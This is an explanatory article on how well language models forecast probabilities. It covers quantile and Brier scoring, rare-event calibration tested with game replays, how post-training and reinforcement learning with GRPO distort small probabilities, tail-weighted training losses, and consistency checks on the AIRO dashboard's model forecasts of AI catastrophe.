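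### What a high p90 costs

The researchers compared the pinball losses at each quantile and found that the reversal came mainly from the p90. For the game quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the p90 fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270, while the correlation at the p10 hardly changed. More capable models raised their p90 in line with the growth trend but left their p10 roughly where weaker models put it.

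A simplified example shows how this affects the score. Suppose that three measles seasons in four are ordinary, with 300 cases in the week of interest, and the fourth is severe, with 5,000. Model A extends the early growth cautiously and gives a p90 of 1,000. Model B extends it fully and gives a p90 of 20,000. At the p90, the pinball loss is 0.1 per case if the forecast is too high and 0.9 per case if it is too low:

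| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated p90 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Loss in an ordinary season | 70 | 1,970 |
| Loss in a severe season | 3,600 | 1,500 |
| Average loss | about 950 | about 1,850 |
| Stated chance of more than 1,000 cases | 10% | 30% |
| Average Brier score on that question | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Both p90s are wrong, since the correct value is 5,000. Model B's loss is 28 times Model A's in an ordinary season and about twice Model A's on average. But Model B's answer to the yes-or-no question is closer to the true chance of 25%, so it has the better Brier score.

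The models' 90th-percentile forecasts (p90s) were too low on average, according to the appendix of Merrill and colleagues' paper, although the paper warns of "overshooting on routine seasons". For the game quantities that often fall, only 61% of outcomes at turn 270 were below the p90, instead of 90%. For measles at 16 weeks, only 21% were. Even the median forecast was too low in about 90% of measles seasons, so growth usually lasted longer than the models forecast.

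More capable models were less likely to set the p90 too low. The share of outcomes below the p90 correlated with capability at +0.53 in the games and +0.54 for measles. Their problem was how far they overshot. At 20 weeks, five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while the Mistral models averaged around 400 at 16 weeks. The averages above 100,000 probably come from a minority of absurd forecasts. Ranking the models by median score would help show whether the reversal also holds for typical forecasts.

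Treasuries in the games are an exception to the pattern. Lee and colleagues report that by turns 240 and 270, about half of the outcomes fell below even the forecasts' 10th percentile, so those forecasts were far too high overall.

### Why the Brier score gives the opposite ranking

On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. The question format doesn't explain the reversal. When Merrill and colleagues calculated yes-or-no forecasts from the models' five quantiles, the correlation was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS.

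They also scored the 16-week measles forecasts at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. The CRPS result differs because the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, including ones far above these nine. Model B gives at least a 10% chance of exceeding every level up to 20,000 cases, so each threshold between 5,000 and 20,000 adds at least 0.01 to its CRPS in every season. That adds up to at least 150, although few people would think to ask a yes-or-no question about 18,000 cases.

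Which score is better depends on the decision the forecast is used for. A hospital deciding whether to prepare for more than 1,000 cases might do better with Model B. A health agency that orders supplies in proportion to the p90 would waste much more money with Model B in an ordinary season, but would run short with Model A in a severe one. The claim in the study's subtitle, that more capable models make worse forecasts "when it matters most", is true only of decisions that depend on how far the upper tail extends.

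Merrill and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Reporting how often outcomes exceed each quantile would also help, because the CRPS alone doesn't show that most of the measles forecasts were too low.

### Telling the model what the numbers are

Adding a general warning, "the current trend may or may not continue", had little effect. It left the correlation at −0.60 for COVID-19 and −0.50 for hyperinflation. For housing, the correlation weakened to −0.26, which was not significant.

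When the prompt gave the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the city and the price index removed the reversal for housing, but naming the country and period of a hyperinflation made no difference.

Failure to recognize the economic situation doesn't explain the hyperinflation result. The researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, and 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. The other two correctly described the boom that preceded Indonesia's crisis. In a forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that currency reform might stabilize prices but still followed the trend, giving a median about seven million times too high.

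The COVID-19 improvement may reflect leakage rather than good judgment, because a model that knows the country and the date may remember what happened next. A measles prompt that described the numbers only as showing a communicable disease in a population is a better test. Adding that description changed the correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks.

Lee and colleagues compared a smaller set of measles forecasts that models made both with and without an explicit label. Without the label, 85.5% of outcomes exceeded the p75, and with it, 91.8% did. Outcomes should exceed a correct p75 at most 25% of the time. The label seems to have led the models to lower their upper quantiles, which would prevent some huge overshoots but worsen the more common error of forecasting too low.

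### Reasoning, search and newer models

The main tests on epidemics, prices and disease records used the models' lowest reasoning setting, but more reasoning doesn't appear to solve the problem. On 300 measles series, extended reasoning changed the scores of three of the most capable models by less than 5% at 16 and 20 weeks. In the Freeciv games, the correlation among the 11 models that reasoned by default was −0.56 at turn 270, though with so few models this was not significant (p = 0.073).

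A more serious limitation is that the models could not search for news. A real forecaster could learn that a lockdown has begun or that a government has introduced a new currency. The models received twelve unlabeled numbers, much less than a user would normally provide. The study therefore shows how models extend a trend when they have little other information, and its results may not apply to forecasting systems that search for news.

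The November paper by Lee and colleagues covers 24 models, including newer ones such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, again mostly with little reasoning. The researchers restarted each saved game 1,000 times with different random numbers, so they could compare a forecast with a distribution of outcomes instead of a single outcome. In Freeciv, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.59 on distributional questions and positive at every horizon up to turn 210. In the May study, the correlation at turn 210 was −0.36.

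Newer models may have improved, but the questions also changed. The November set of distributional questions has none about treasuries, which produced the clearest reversal in May. It also stops at turn 210 and leaves out the least capable models from the earlier study.

The paper's new epidemic simulations, where the correlation was +0.75, differ even more from those in May. The new prompt gave the disease's parameters and a population of 5,000. In one of the four simulations, 3,994 people had caught the disease by the time of the forecast, so there could be at most 1,006 new infections. The May result might depend on a quantity with no obvious limit and a prompt that doesn't explain what could stop its growth. Researchers could test this by giving the newer models the original treasury questions and unlabeled epidemics.

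More capable models did better, but the newer Freeciv forecasts were still poor. The ranges between the models' 5% and 95% quantiles contained only 22% to 77% of outcomes, when they should have contained 90%. No model beat a simple rule that added the average change in the other games to the current value, though the rule used data that the models didn't have. At turn 210, 55.8% of outcomes exceeded the forecasts' 75th percentile, when only 25% should have, so here too the upper tails were mostly too low.

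There is no useful human comparison yet. In a pilot for the original benchmark, ten people answered 24 distributional questions, and their combined forecast was about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly across the possible ranges.

Tests on current events should be more informative. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced plans to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in fall 2026. These would test distributional forecasts by systems that can search. But if few of the questions are about exponentially growing quantities, a good average score would not show that the problem has been solved.

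### Rare events with known probabilities

The 1,000 replays also provide a direct test of small probabilities, because the share of replays in which an event happens is a good estimate of its true chance. Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, in which disasters such as plane crashes happen partly at random. They asked 940 yes-or-no questions about events that happened in at least one replay but no more than 5% of them.

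The average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. None of the 24 models beat a forecaster who always said 5%, although that forecaster benefited from knowing the upper limit. More capable models overestimated less. On 300 similar questions about Freeciv, the average true probability was 2% and the models' averages ranged from 13% to 34%.

These results may not reflect a bias specific to rare events. The researchers grouped questions by true probability, and with that grouping random error makes forecasts of rare events look too high, as in the earlier example with human forecasters. The models also saw only a report on each game, not its full state. In Freeciv they could barely tell likely events from unlikely ones. On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the correlation between the forecast and the true probability was only 0.19.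 The models also gave much too little probability to events that were almost certain.

In a test of eight models on five Micropolis cities, forecasts of rare events were about 15 percentage points too high when each prompt contained one question, but about 7 points too high when it contained 50. This was partly because the prompt used 0.65 as an example of how to write an answer, and GPT-5 Mini gave exactly that number on about a quarter of the single-question prompts. Excluding all answers of 0.65 reduced the difference between the formats but didn't remove it. An evaluator could easily mistake an effect of the prompt's format for a model's estimate of how likely rare events are.

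Models also struggled with conditional probabilities. The researchers revealed one later fact about a Freeciv game, such as the loss of three cities, and asked for a new forecast. When the fact mattered, models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction. But across all these questions, forecasts moved by an average of 17 percentage points while the true probability changed by only about 7, and accuracy didn't improve overall.

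A thousand replays are still too few to measure the smallest probabilities, because an event that never happens in 1,000 replays could have a true chance of up to about 0.3%. But a Micropolis replay takes about a tenth of a second, so 100,000 replays of one city would take around three hours on a single processor core. That many replays would be enough to measure a probability of 0.1% to within about 0.02 percentage points, and to test whether a model can distinguish it from 0.2%.

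## Whether fine-tuning compresses tail probabilities

Almost every model in the tests so far had gone through post-training, and some researchers suspect that this stage compresses small probabilities. "Compression" can mean three errors, each of which needs a different correction. A model's probabilities can be hedged toward 50%, which overstates rare events. Its predicted range of outcomes can be too narrow, which understates the extremes at both ends and puts forecasts on yes-or-no questions too close to 0% or 100%. Or its whole forecast can be shifted up or down, which overstates one extreme and understates the other.

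Suppose the correct forecast is a normal distribution with a 2% chance of a very high value and a 2% chance of a very low one. Errors of moderate size would change those probabilities as follows:

| Error | Chance of the high extreme | Chance of the low extreme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Hedging (log odds multiplied by 0.8) | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Narrowing (spread reduced by a fifth) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
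| Displacement (shifted up by one standard deviation) | 15% | 0.1% |

With enough outcomes, researchers can tell these errors apart. If a model hedges, events it puts at 4% happen less often than 4% of the time, and events it puts at 96% happen more often than 96% of the time. If its range is too narrow, too many outcomes fall outside it on both sides. If its forecasts are displaced, the misses fall mostly on one side. To show that post-training caused an error, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after post-training, using the same questions and extracting the forecasts in the same way, because even a clear pattern in the finished model wouldn't show what caused it.

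### Early comparisons and the case for hedging

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. It plots the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each answer letter on multiple-choice exam questions against how often that letter was correct. The expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it. The plots cover token probabilities on questions with known answers, not stated probabilities of future events, so they don't prove that post-training ruins calibration in general, although people often cite them as proof that it does. An average error also doesn't show how a probability of 1% changed.

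*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that post-trained models could still state fairly good probabilities. On three sets of quiz questions, the models' stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. Dai and colleagues later found a similar pattern for Llama-3.3-70B on forecasting questions. Post-training may therefore make token probabilities too extreme while leaving stated probabilities accurate or too cautious.

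Alur and colleagues say only that training on human preferences is a likely cause of the hedging they observed. Platt scaling would have improved the superforecasters' forecasts too, even though superforecasters have had no post-training. Models could have learned to hedge from human writing, or averaging several runs could have made their forecasts moderate.

A more recent measurement fits the idea that released models overstate the probabilities of unlikely events. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the outcomes of news events. They compared the trained versions with the original on 965 new questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". The trained versions gave many more low probabilities, and the best of them had an expected calibration error of 0.043, compared with 0.110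 for the original.

The original model's forecasts were therefore probably too high on average. Hedging could explain this, but a general bias toward "yes" would also raise low forecasts. For likely events, hedging would make forecasts too low, whereas a bias toward "yes" would make them too high. The study calls the original model its "base model", but OpenAI had already post-trained it, so the comparison can't show what that earlier training did.

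### Llama before and after post-training

Merrill and colleagues tested models from many companies and also ran a controlled comparison using two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released each size as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an "instruct" model, which also had post-training.

All four models received the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 series that grew in a straight line. Each prompt contained 60 numbers and no instructions, and the model continued the series ten times. The researchers used those ten continuations as the forecast distribution and scored it with the CRPS. They then counted the epidemics for which the instruct model's error was at least ten times the base model's:

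| Steps ahead | 70B | 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 27% | 51% |
| 210 | 41% | 63% |

On the straight-line series, no forecast 210 steps ahead had an error that much larger. Post-training also worsened more of the larger model's forecasts. On the epidemics, the median error at 210 steps was about 20% higher for the 70B instruct model than for its base version, but for the 405B instruct model it was 34 times as high as for its base version. Even without post-training, the 405B model's average error, excluding the most extreme cases, was about 22 times the 70B model's.

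These results look most like displacement. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than the number of infections that occurred. The trimmed average error of the 405B instruct model was about 10^16, so the largest errors must come from forecasts that were too high. Post-training seems to have made the models follow the early exponential growth further. But an error score doesn't measure the spread of the ten continuations, so their range could also have narrowed.

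The experiment also can't show which part of post-training was responsible. The instruct versions had gone through instruction tuning, training on human preferences, safety training and training on answer formats, and Meta hasn't released the versions in between. The models also didn't state any probabilities. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had to use continuations of raw numbers, which people don't normally ask an instruct model for. Ten continuations are too few to measure a 1% tail, and the sampling method excluded the least likely tokens at every step. The results are strong evidence that post-training can greatly worsen this kind of extrapolation, but little evidence about whether it would raise a stated 1% to 3% or lower it to 0.3%.

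### How training on outcomes can push forecasts to zero

Developers can also fine-tune a model directly on the outcomes of past questions. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, each ending in a probability. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward based on its probability and the actual outcome, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Whether the model learns honest probabilities depends on a technical detail, even though the scoring rule is proper, which means that honest probabilities earn the highest expected reward.

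The standard form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular version of this method, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division removes the information about how severe a mistake was.

Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and half the model's answers say 1% while the other half say 0.1%. Under the log score, the answers of 0.1% score 0.009 higher when the event doesn't happen and 2.3 lower when it does, so the answers of 1% score higher on average. But dividing the scores by their standard deviation makes the gap 2 in both cases. The answers of 0.1% then score higher 99 times out of 100 and lower by the same amount the other time, so training favors them. The same happens under the Brier score.

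Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive what the division does in large groups. For a yes-or-no question, the model in effect learns from a false probability q′ instead of the true probability q:

q′/(1 − q′) = q/(1 − q) × σ₀/σ₁

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens, and σ₀ is the standard deviation when it doesn't. If the sampled answers are all close to some forecast p, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is about p/(1 − p) under any smooth, strictly proper score. Training therefore pulls a model that correctly forecasts 1% toward odds of 1 to 9,801, or about 0.01%. The false target falls as the model's forecasts fall, so for any event with a chance below 50%, the forecasts keep falling until they reach the lowest answer allowed.

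Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this in a small artificial test. Questions came from 20 categories with known probabilities, and the model could give any whole percentage from 1 to 99. Trained with standard GRPO, it answered 99% for every category above 50% and 1% for every category below, whether the true chance was 40% or 2%. Without the division, the expected calibration error fell from 0.239 to 0.002. Similarly, when a real language model predicted the results of gene experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Two other common training algorithms also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

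The problem barely affected accuracy. In the artificial test, 75% of answers were on the correct side of 50% with or without the division. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern on real events. When they trained models with the division, the Brier and log scores got steadily worse, mostly because the forecasts became too extreme, but the models picked the right outcome about as often.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with the Brier score as the reward. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model wrote that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered 0.000.

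Without the division, only 7.9% of the forecasts were in those outer ranges. This prevents many absurd forecasts of zero, but it could also mean that the model had begun to overstate the probabilities of rare events. The test questions included whether the highest temperature in London on a given day would be 37–38°F, and a forecaster who seldom goes below 10% will do badly on many questions of that kind. A version trained on 110,000 questions, with penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, put 13.1% of its forecasts in the outer ranges. We would need to know how often the events with low forecasts happened to tell which share was closest to correct.

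Training on outcomes can still improve forecasts overall. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' best system, which combined seven samples from a model trained with another algorithm, had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training. Ye and colleagues left out the division in their main system and also found a large improvement, most of which came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately. When they gave the original and trained models the same articles, the trained model's Brier score, which sums the squared errors for every possible answer, was about 0.06 better. The articles the trained model had found improved a given model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016.

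### How strongly a reward corrects a small probability

Even without the faulty division, the choice of reward affects how quickly a model learns about rare events. We can measure this by how fast the expected penalty changes as the forecast's log odds change. Let p be the forecast and q the true probability. The pull on the log odds is

p − q under the log score, and 2p(1 − p)(p − q) under the Brier score.

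A positive number means that training pulls the forecast down, and a negative number means that it pulls the forecast up:

| True probability | Forecast | Pull under log score | Pull under Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.009 | 0.00018 |
| 1% | 0.1% | −0.009 | −0.000018 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 |

When the true chance is 0.1% and the forecast is 1%, the Brier score's pull is about fifty times weaker than the log score's. A developer could compensate by training with larger steps, but that would strengthen the pull of every other question too, and the balance between questions matters more. A forecast of 50% that should be 40% pulls about 11 times as hard as the tail error under the log score, and about 280 times as hard under the Brier score. Training on the Brier score will therefore mostly correct forecasts in the middle of the range. The model may then apply the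 same adjustments to small probabilities, whether or not they are right there, much as Platt scaling does.

The second row of the table is more worrying. Under the Brier score, the pull on a forecast ten times too low is only a tenth as strong as the pull on one ten times too high, and the pull vanishes as the forecast approaches zero. If something else in training makes a model's small probabilities too low, the Brier score does very little to raise them.

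The log score doesn't have this weakness, but it is harder to train with. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that the Brier score led to more stable training, possibly because its values stay between 0 and 1. Under the log score, a single surprise can dominate an update. An event that the model had put at 0.01% produces a loss of 9.2 nats if it happens, compared with an average of about 0.5 for the models in Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues' study.

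Developers limit these penalties with a floor, which removes part of the log score's advantage. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues clipped forecasts at 0.1% and 99.9%, so training did not reward their models for distinguishing a 0.1% chance from a 0.001% chance. Ye and colleagues point out that a floor can also make the log score improper. For example, a developer might cap the penalty for very low forecasts at the penalty for a 0.1% forecast, but still give a 0% forecast full credit when the event doesn't happen. If the event has a 0.2% chance, a forecast of 0% then has an expected penalty of 0.0138 nats, compared with 0.0144 for an honest forecast, so the model gets a better reward for calling the event impossible.

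In Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues' comparison, the log-trained model had a lower expected calibration error than the Brier-trained one (0.043 against 0.057) and a better log score. The Brier-trained model had a very slightly better Brier score and was better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. These differences are small, and the researchers found that the gaps in average performance between the two rewards varied with the random seed used in training. We can't tell from ten bins and 965 questions which reward is better for events with a 1% chance.

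### Too few rare events to learn from

Whatever the reward, a model can learn how often rare events happen only if the training data contain some. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained on 6,400 questions, in 200 steps of 32. Suppose 5% of those questions, or 320, concerned independent events that each had a true chance of 0.1%. There is a 73% chance that none of the 320 events happens, in which case training pushes all of these forecasts toward zero. If one does happen, the frequency in the data is 0.3%, three times too high. Either way, the model could not learn the correct probability from outcomes alone in a training run of that size.

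Developers often make the shortage worse by removing questions that seem already settled. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes training on Polymarket questions only if they were priced between 10% and 90% at the forecast date. This filter is sensible because questions priced near 50% are the most informative about a model's everyday errors. But the model is never trained on events that the market considered rare, so its 1% forecasts depend on how well it generalizes from less extreme questions.

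Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. A single outcome is a very noisy sign of an event's probability, and similar events are scarce. They warn that training on outcomes for long enough can drive forecasts toward 0% or 100%, and suggest stopping early or using market prices as additional training targets.

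Market prices are an appealing training target for rare events because a single outcome is a noisy measure of the true chance. If that chance is 2%, a single outcome has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Averaging about 200 similar events would reduce this to one point, but a market price might be that accurate for a single event. However, prices near zero can be too high, so a model trained on them could learn to overstate rare events. Lee, Yang and colleagues also note that a model trained only on prices would struggle to beat the market.

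One compromise they describe is to accept any forecast within 15 points of the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the price is 60% and the event happens, forecasts from 60% to 75% count as correct. This rule is too coarse for small probabilities. If the price is 2% and the event doesn't happen, every forecast from 0% to 2% counts as correct, so training treats 1% and 0.01% the same.

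Noise can be a problem even when similar cases are plentiful. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained models to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games, with the betting market as a reference. They report that reinforcement learning from outcomes made calibration worse in practice, although the reward was proper.

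Simulated worlds could help here, because a game can be replayed many times and a model trained to predict the share of replays in which an event happens. For an event with a 1% chance, that share has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points over 1,000 replays, compared with 10 points for a single outcome. It isn't clear, though, that training on plane crashes in a city-building game would improve forecasts of coups.

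### Losses that emphasize the tail

Another approach changes the training loss so that errors about extremes count for more. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) tested this on wind speed forecasts for 124 UK weather stations. They defined an extreme as a speed above 12.5 meters per second, which about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded. The baseline models minimized the ordinary CRPS. The researchers then added to this loss either a threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts errors above that threshold a second time, or a direct penalty for poor tail calibration.

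They tried both on three kinds of model. One was a simple linear model. Another was a neural network that chose the center and spread of a bell-shaped curve, and the third was a more flexible network that generated samples. Compared with the baselines, the results on later data were:

| Model | Added to the loss | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Tail penalty | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.8% worse |
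| Linear | Weighted CRPS | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.1% worse |
| Curve network | Tail penalty | 2% better | 16% worse | 0.1% worse |
| Curve network | Weighted CRPS | 49% better | 10% better | 0.1% worse |
| Sample network | Tail penalty | 57% better | 42% worse | 1.0% worse |
| Sample network | Weighted CRPS | 49% better | 1% better | 0.2% worse |

The linear model's overall calibration worsened by 187%, but it was good to begin with, and the model's tail calibration improved by more in absolute terms. The weighted CRPS seems the better choice here because it improved tail calibration by nearly half in all three models and did little harm elsewhere.

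The trade-off arises because the models can't match the true distribution exactly. If a model could, the same forecast would minimize the ordinary CRPS and both modified losses. Language models are far more flexible than a linear formula, so they might lose less accuracy on common outcomes. But they would also have far fewer extremes to learn from than the wind models did. The wind data cover 21 months at 124 stations, which would give about 2,000 speeds above the threshold if few observations were missing.

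Wessel and colleagues also trained each kind of network 100 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. With the ordinary CRPS, the 100 versions had nearly identical average scores and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. Adding the weighted CRPS greatly reduced this variation. A developer who trains one language model and checks only its average score could therefore get good or bad tail calibration by chance and not know which.

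Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues have tried something similar on a language model. One of their five rewards, called Beta(2,8), gives more weight to low probabilities than to high ones. In the notation used earlier for decision thresholds, its weight is

w(c) = 72c(1 − c)^7

Training with this reward reduced GPT-OSS-120B's expected calibration error from 0.110 to 0.045 and significantly improved its Brier score. Its calibration was then about as good as the log-trained model's, though the main comparison used only one training run per reward.

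However, Beta(2,8) gives little weight to the far tail. Its weight peaks at a threshold of 12.5% and falls to zero as the threshold approaches zero. When both are scaled to the same average weight, Beta(2,8) gives less weight than the Brier score to thresholds below about 1.5%, and only a fourteenth as much at 0.1%. It might help a model distinguish 5% from 15%, but it is a worse choice than the Brier score for teaching a model to distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

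A better test would use a weight that stays high near zero, such as the log score's, and train several versions with different random seeds. It would also need thousands of questions about rare events, without filtering out any that seem settled. For forecasts of whole distributions, developers could add the threshold-weighted CRPS to the reward, as Wessel and colleagues did for wind speed.

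## Model forecasts of catastrophe and how to check them without outcomes

Developers can't train or score a forecaster on global catastrophes in the usual way, because there are almost no past outcomes to use. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of language models' estimates of how likely various disasters are. Even without outcomes, researchers can check whether these forecasts are consistent, since two forecasts that contradict each other can't both be right.

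### How AIRO works

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, limited to one per model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Since only two companies trained these models, they may well make the same mistakes.

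In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the main sources. AIRO repeats this every week. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the models' forecasts, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

With so few models, the headline median depends heavily on which ones qualify. For a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, the launch forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%, so the middle two forecasts must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. If a new model that answered 1.5% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to between 3% and 3.75% without any change in the actual risk.

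AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. The models estimate the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, and of one in which AI is the proximate cause, over periods from six months to the end of the century. They also forecast whether AI will disempower humanity and how much cumulative harm will come from AI-related incidents, including human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and incidents involving misaligned AI. The thresholds for these incidents are far lower, and deaths, illness or economic damage can meet them. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages, which values a death at $2.2 million.

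### Comparison with the expert panel

The institute also surveys people, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median expert gave considerably lower probabilities than the models did:

| Event | Deadline | AIRO models, 10 September 2026 | Expert panel, May–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| | 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| | 2050 | 6% | 2% |
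| | 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 12 months | 0.04% | – |
| | 2030 | 1.1% | – |
| | 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| | 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute calls the two questions "similar", but their definitions of catastrophe differ slightly. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. AIRO's launch post gives no five-year limit. Few imaginable disasters would meet only one definition, so the wording probably doesn't explain a threefold gap.

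The models' forecasts may also assume faster AI progress than the experts' forecasts do, which might explain more of the gap. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert on the panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures were 5% and 10%, not far below AIRO's.

Comparisons with other surveys can mislead if the thresholds differ. The same panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. The survey's examples of a catastrophe were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Both results are compatible with the estimate of 0.3% by 2030, because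 an event can cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone.

### Why a good benchmark record may not carry over

To support AIRO, the institute points to ForecastBench, where the best systems now match superforecasters. It says only that this gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may be state of the art, and describes automated forecasting as a supplement to asking people. It also says that AIRO's forecasts under different policies are preliminary.

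That caution is justified because errors in probabilities below 5% barely change ForecastBench scores, and AIRO's estimate for 2030 is about 0.5%. The models also have no base rate to start from, because no catastrophe caused by AI has happened.

Judging forecasts of catastrophe by outcomes could reward the wrong forecasters for decades. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives the example of a disaster with a 2% chance each year. Such a disaster would take 50 years on average to occur, and until then forecasters who said roughly 0% would score best.

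Models' training data also includes people's opinions about these risks. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models without web access a question from a large survey of AI researchers. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers.

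Such close agreement among models is not strong evidence for 10%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and other explanations may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Several well-known estimates are also near 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable". But the models didn't all repeat one number. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the lowest-priced models to 13.2% among the highest-priced, and expensive models tend to be more capable.

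AIRO's models can search the web, so they could find the expert panel's figures, news coverage of AIRO, or their own previous forecasts. They evidently did not just copy the panel, because their estimate for 2050 is three times as high. A useful experiment would be to run the same models with and without access to published estimates. If blocking access changed the forecasts substantially, the original forecasts would partly reflect human opinion.

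### Deadlines, thresholds and parts of a whole

The simplest check is that loosening an event's definition must never lower its forecast probability. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050, and any event that kills 800 million people also kills at least 100,000. AIRO's published medians pass this check, since they rise with each later deadline and the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe is always below that of a catastrophe from any cause.

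Surveys of people can fail this check. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* points out that AI researchers' median answer was 5% for the question Kauk later used, but 10% for a question about the same outcome resulting from a loss of control over AI. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Each researcher may still have been consistent, since different people may have answered the two questions.

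A stricter check is whether the probabilities of an event's parts add up to the probability of the whole. In a 2024 contest, Metaculus asked for three probabilities about the total value of all cryptocurrencies on a given day: that it would exceed $1.5 trillion, that it would exceed $2 trillion, and that it would fall between the two. The last two should add up to the first. Their sum averaged 1.02 times the first probability for the median of ten Pro Forecasters and 1.24 times for the median of the nine top bots. Most individual bots did considerably worse.

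Those bots used models that are now old, but newer ones also contradict themselves when they answer related questions separately. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write variants of each ForecastBench question, which GPT-5.1 then answered with web search. They tested three rules:

- An event and its negation must sum to 100%. The average squared error was 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points.
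- A full set of mutually exclusive outcomes must sum to 100%. The average squared error was 0.224, or a typical gap of about 47 points.
- A candidate can't be more likely to win by 5% of the vote than by 1%. Violations of rules like this one appear to have been much smaller.

Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so a minority of very bad cases could account for much of the first two results. Some of the inconsistency was random, since averaging ten runs reduced violations of the first two rules by 42% and of the third by 53%.

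Adjusting forecasts afterward can create new contradictions. Platt scaling increased violations of the first two rules by 28% and also made these forecasts less accurate. If three outcomes each have a probability of 33.3%, multiplying their log odds by √3 lowers each to 23%, so they sum to only 69%. Taking the median of several models' forecasts can cause the same problem. If three models each give 80% to a different one of three possible causes of a disaster and 10% to each of the others, the median for every cause is 10%, and the medians sum to 30%.

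### Betting against a model

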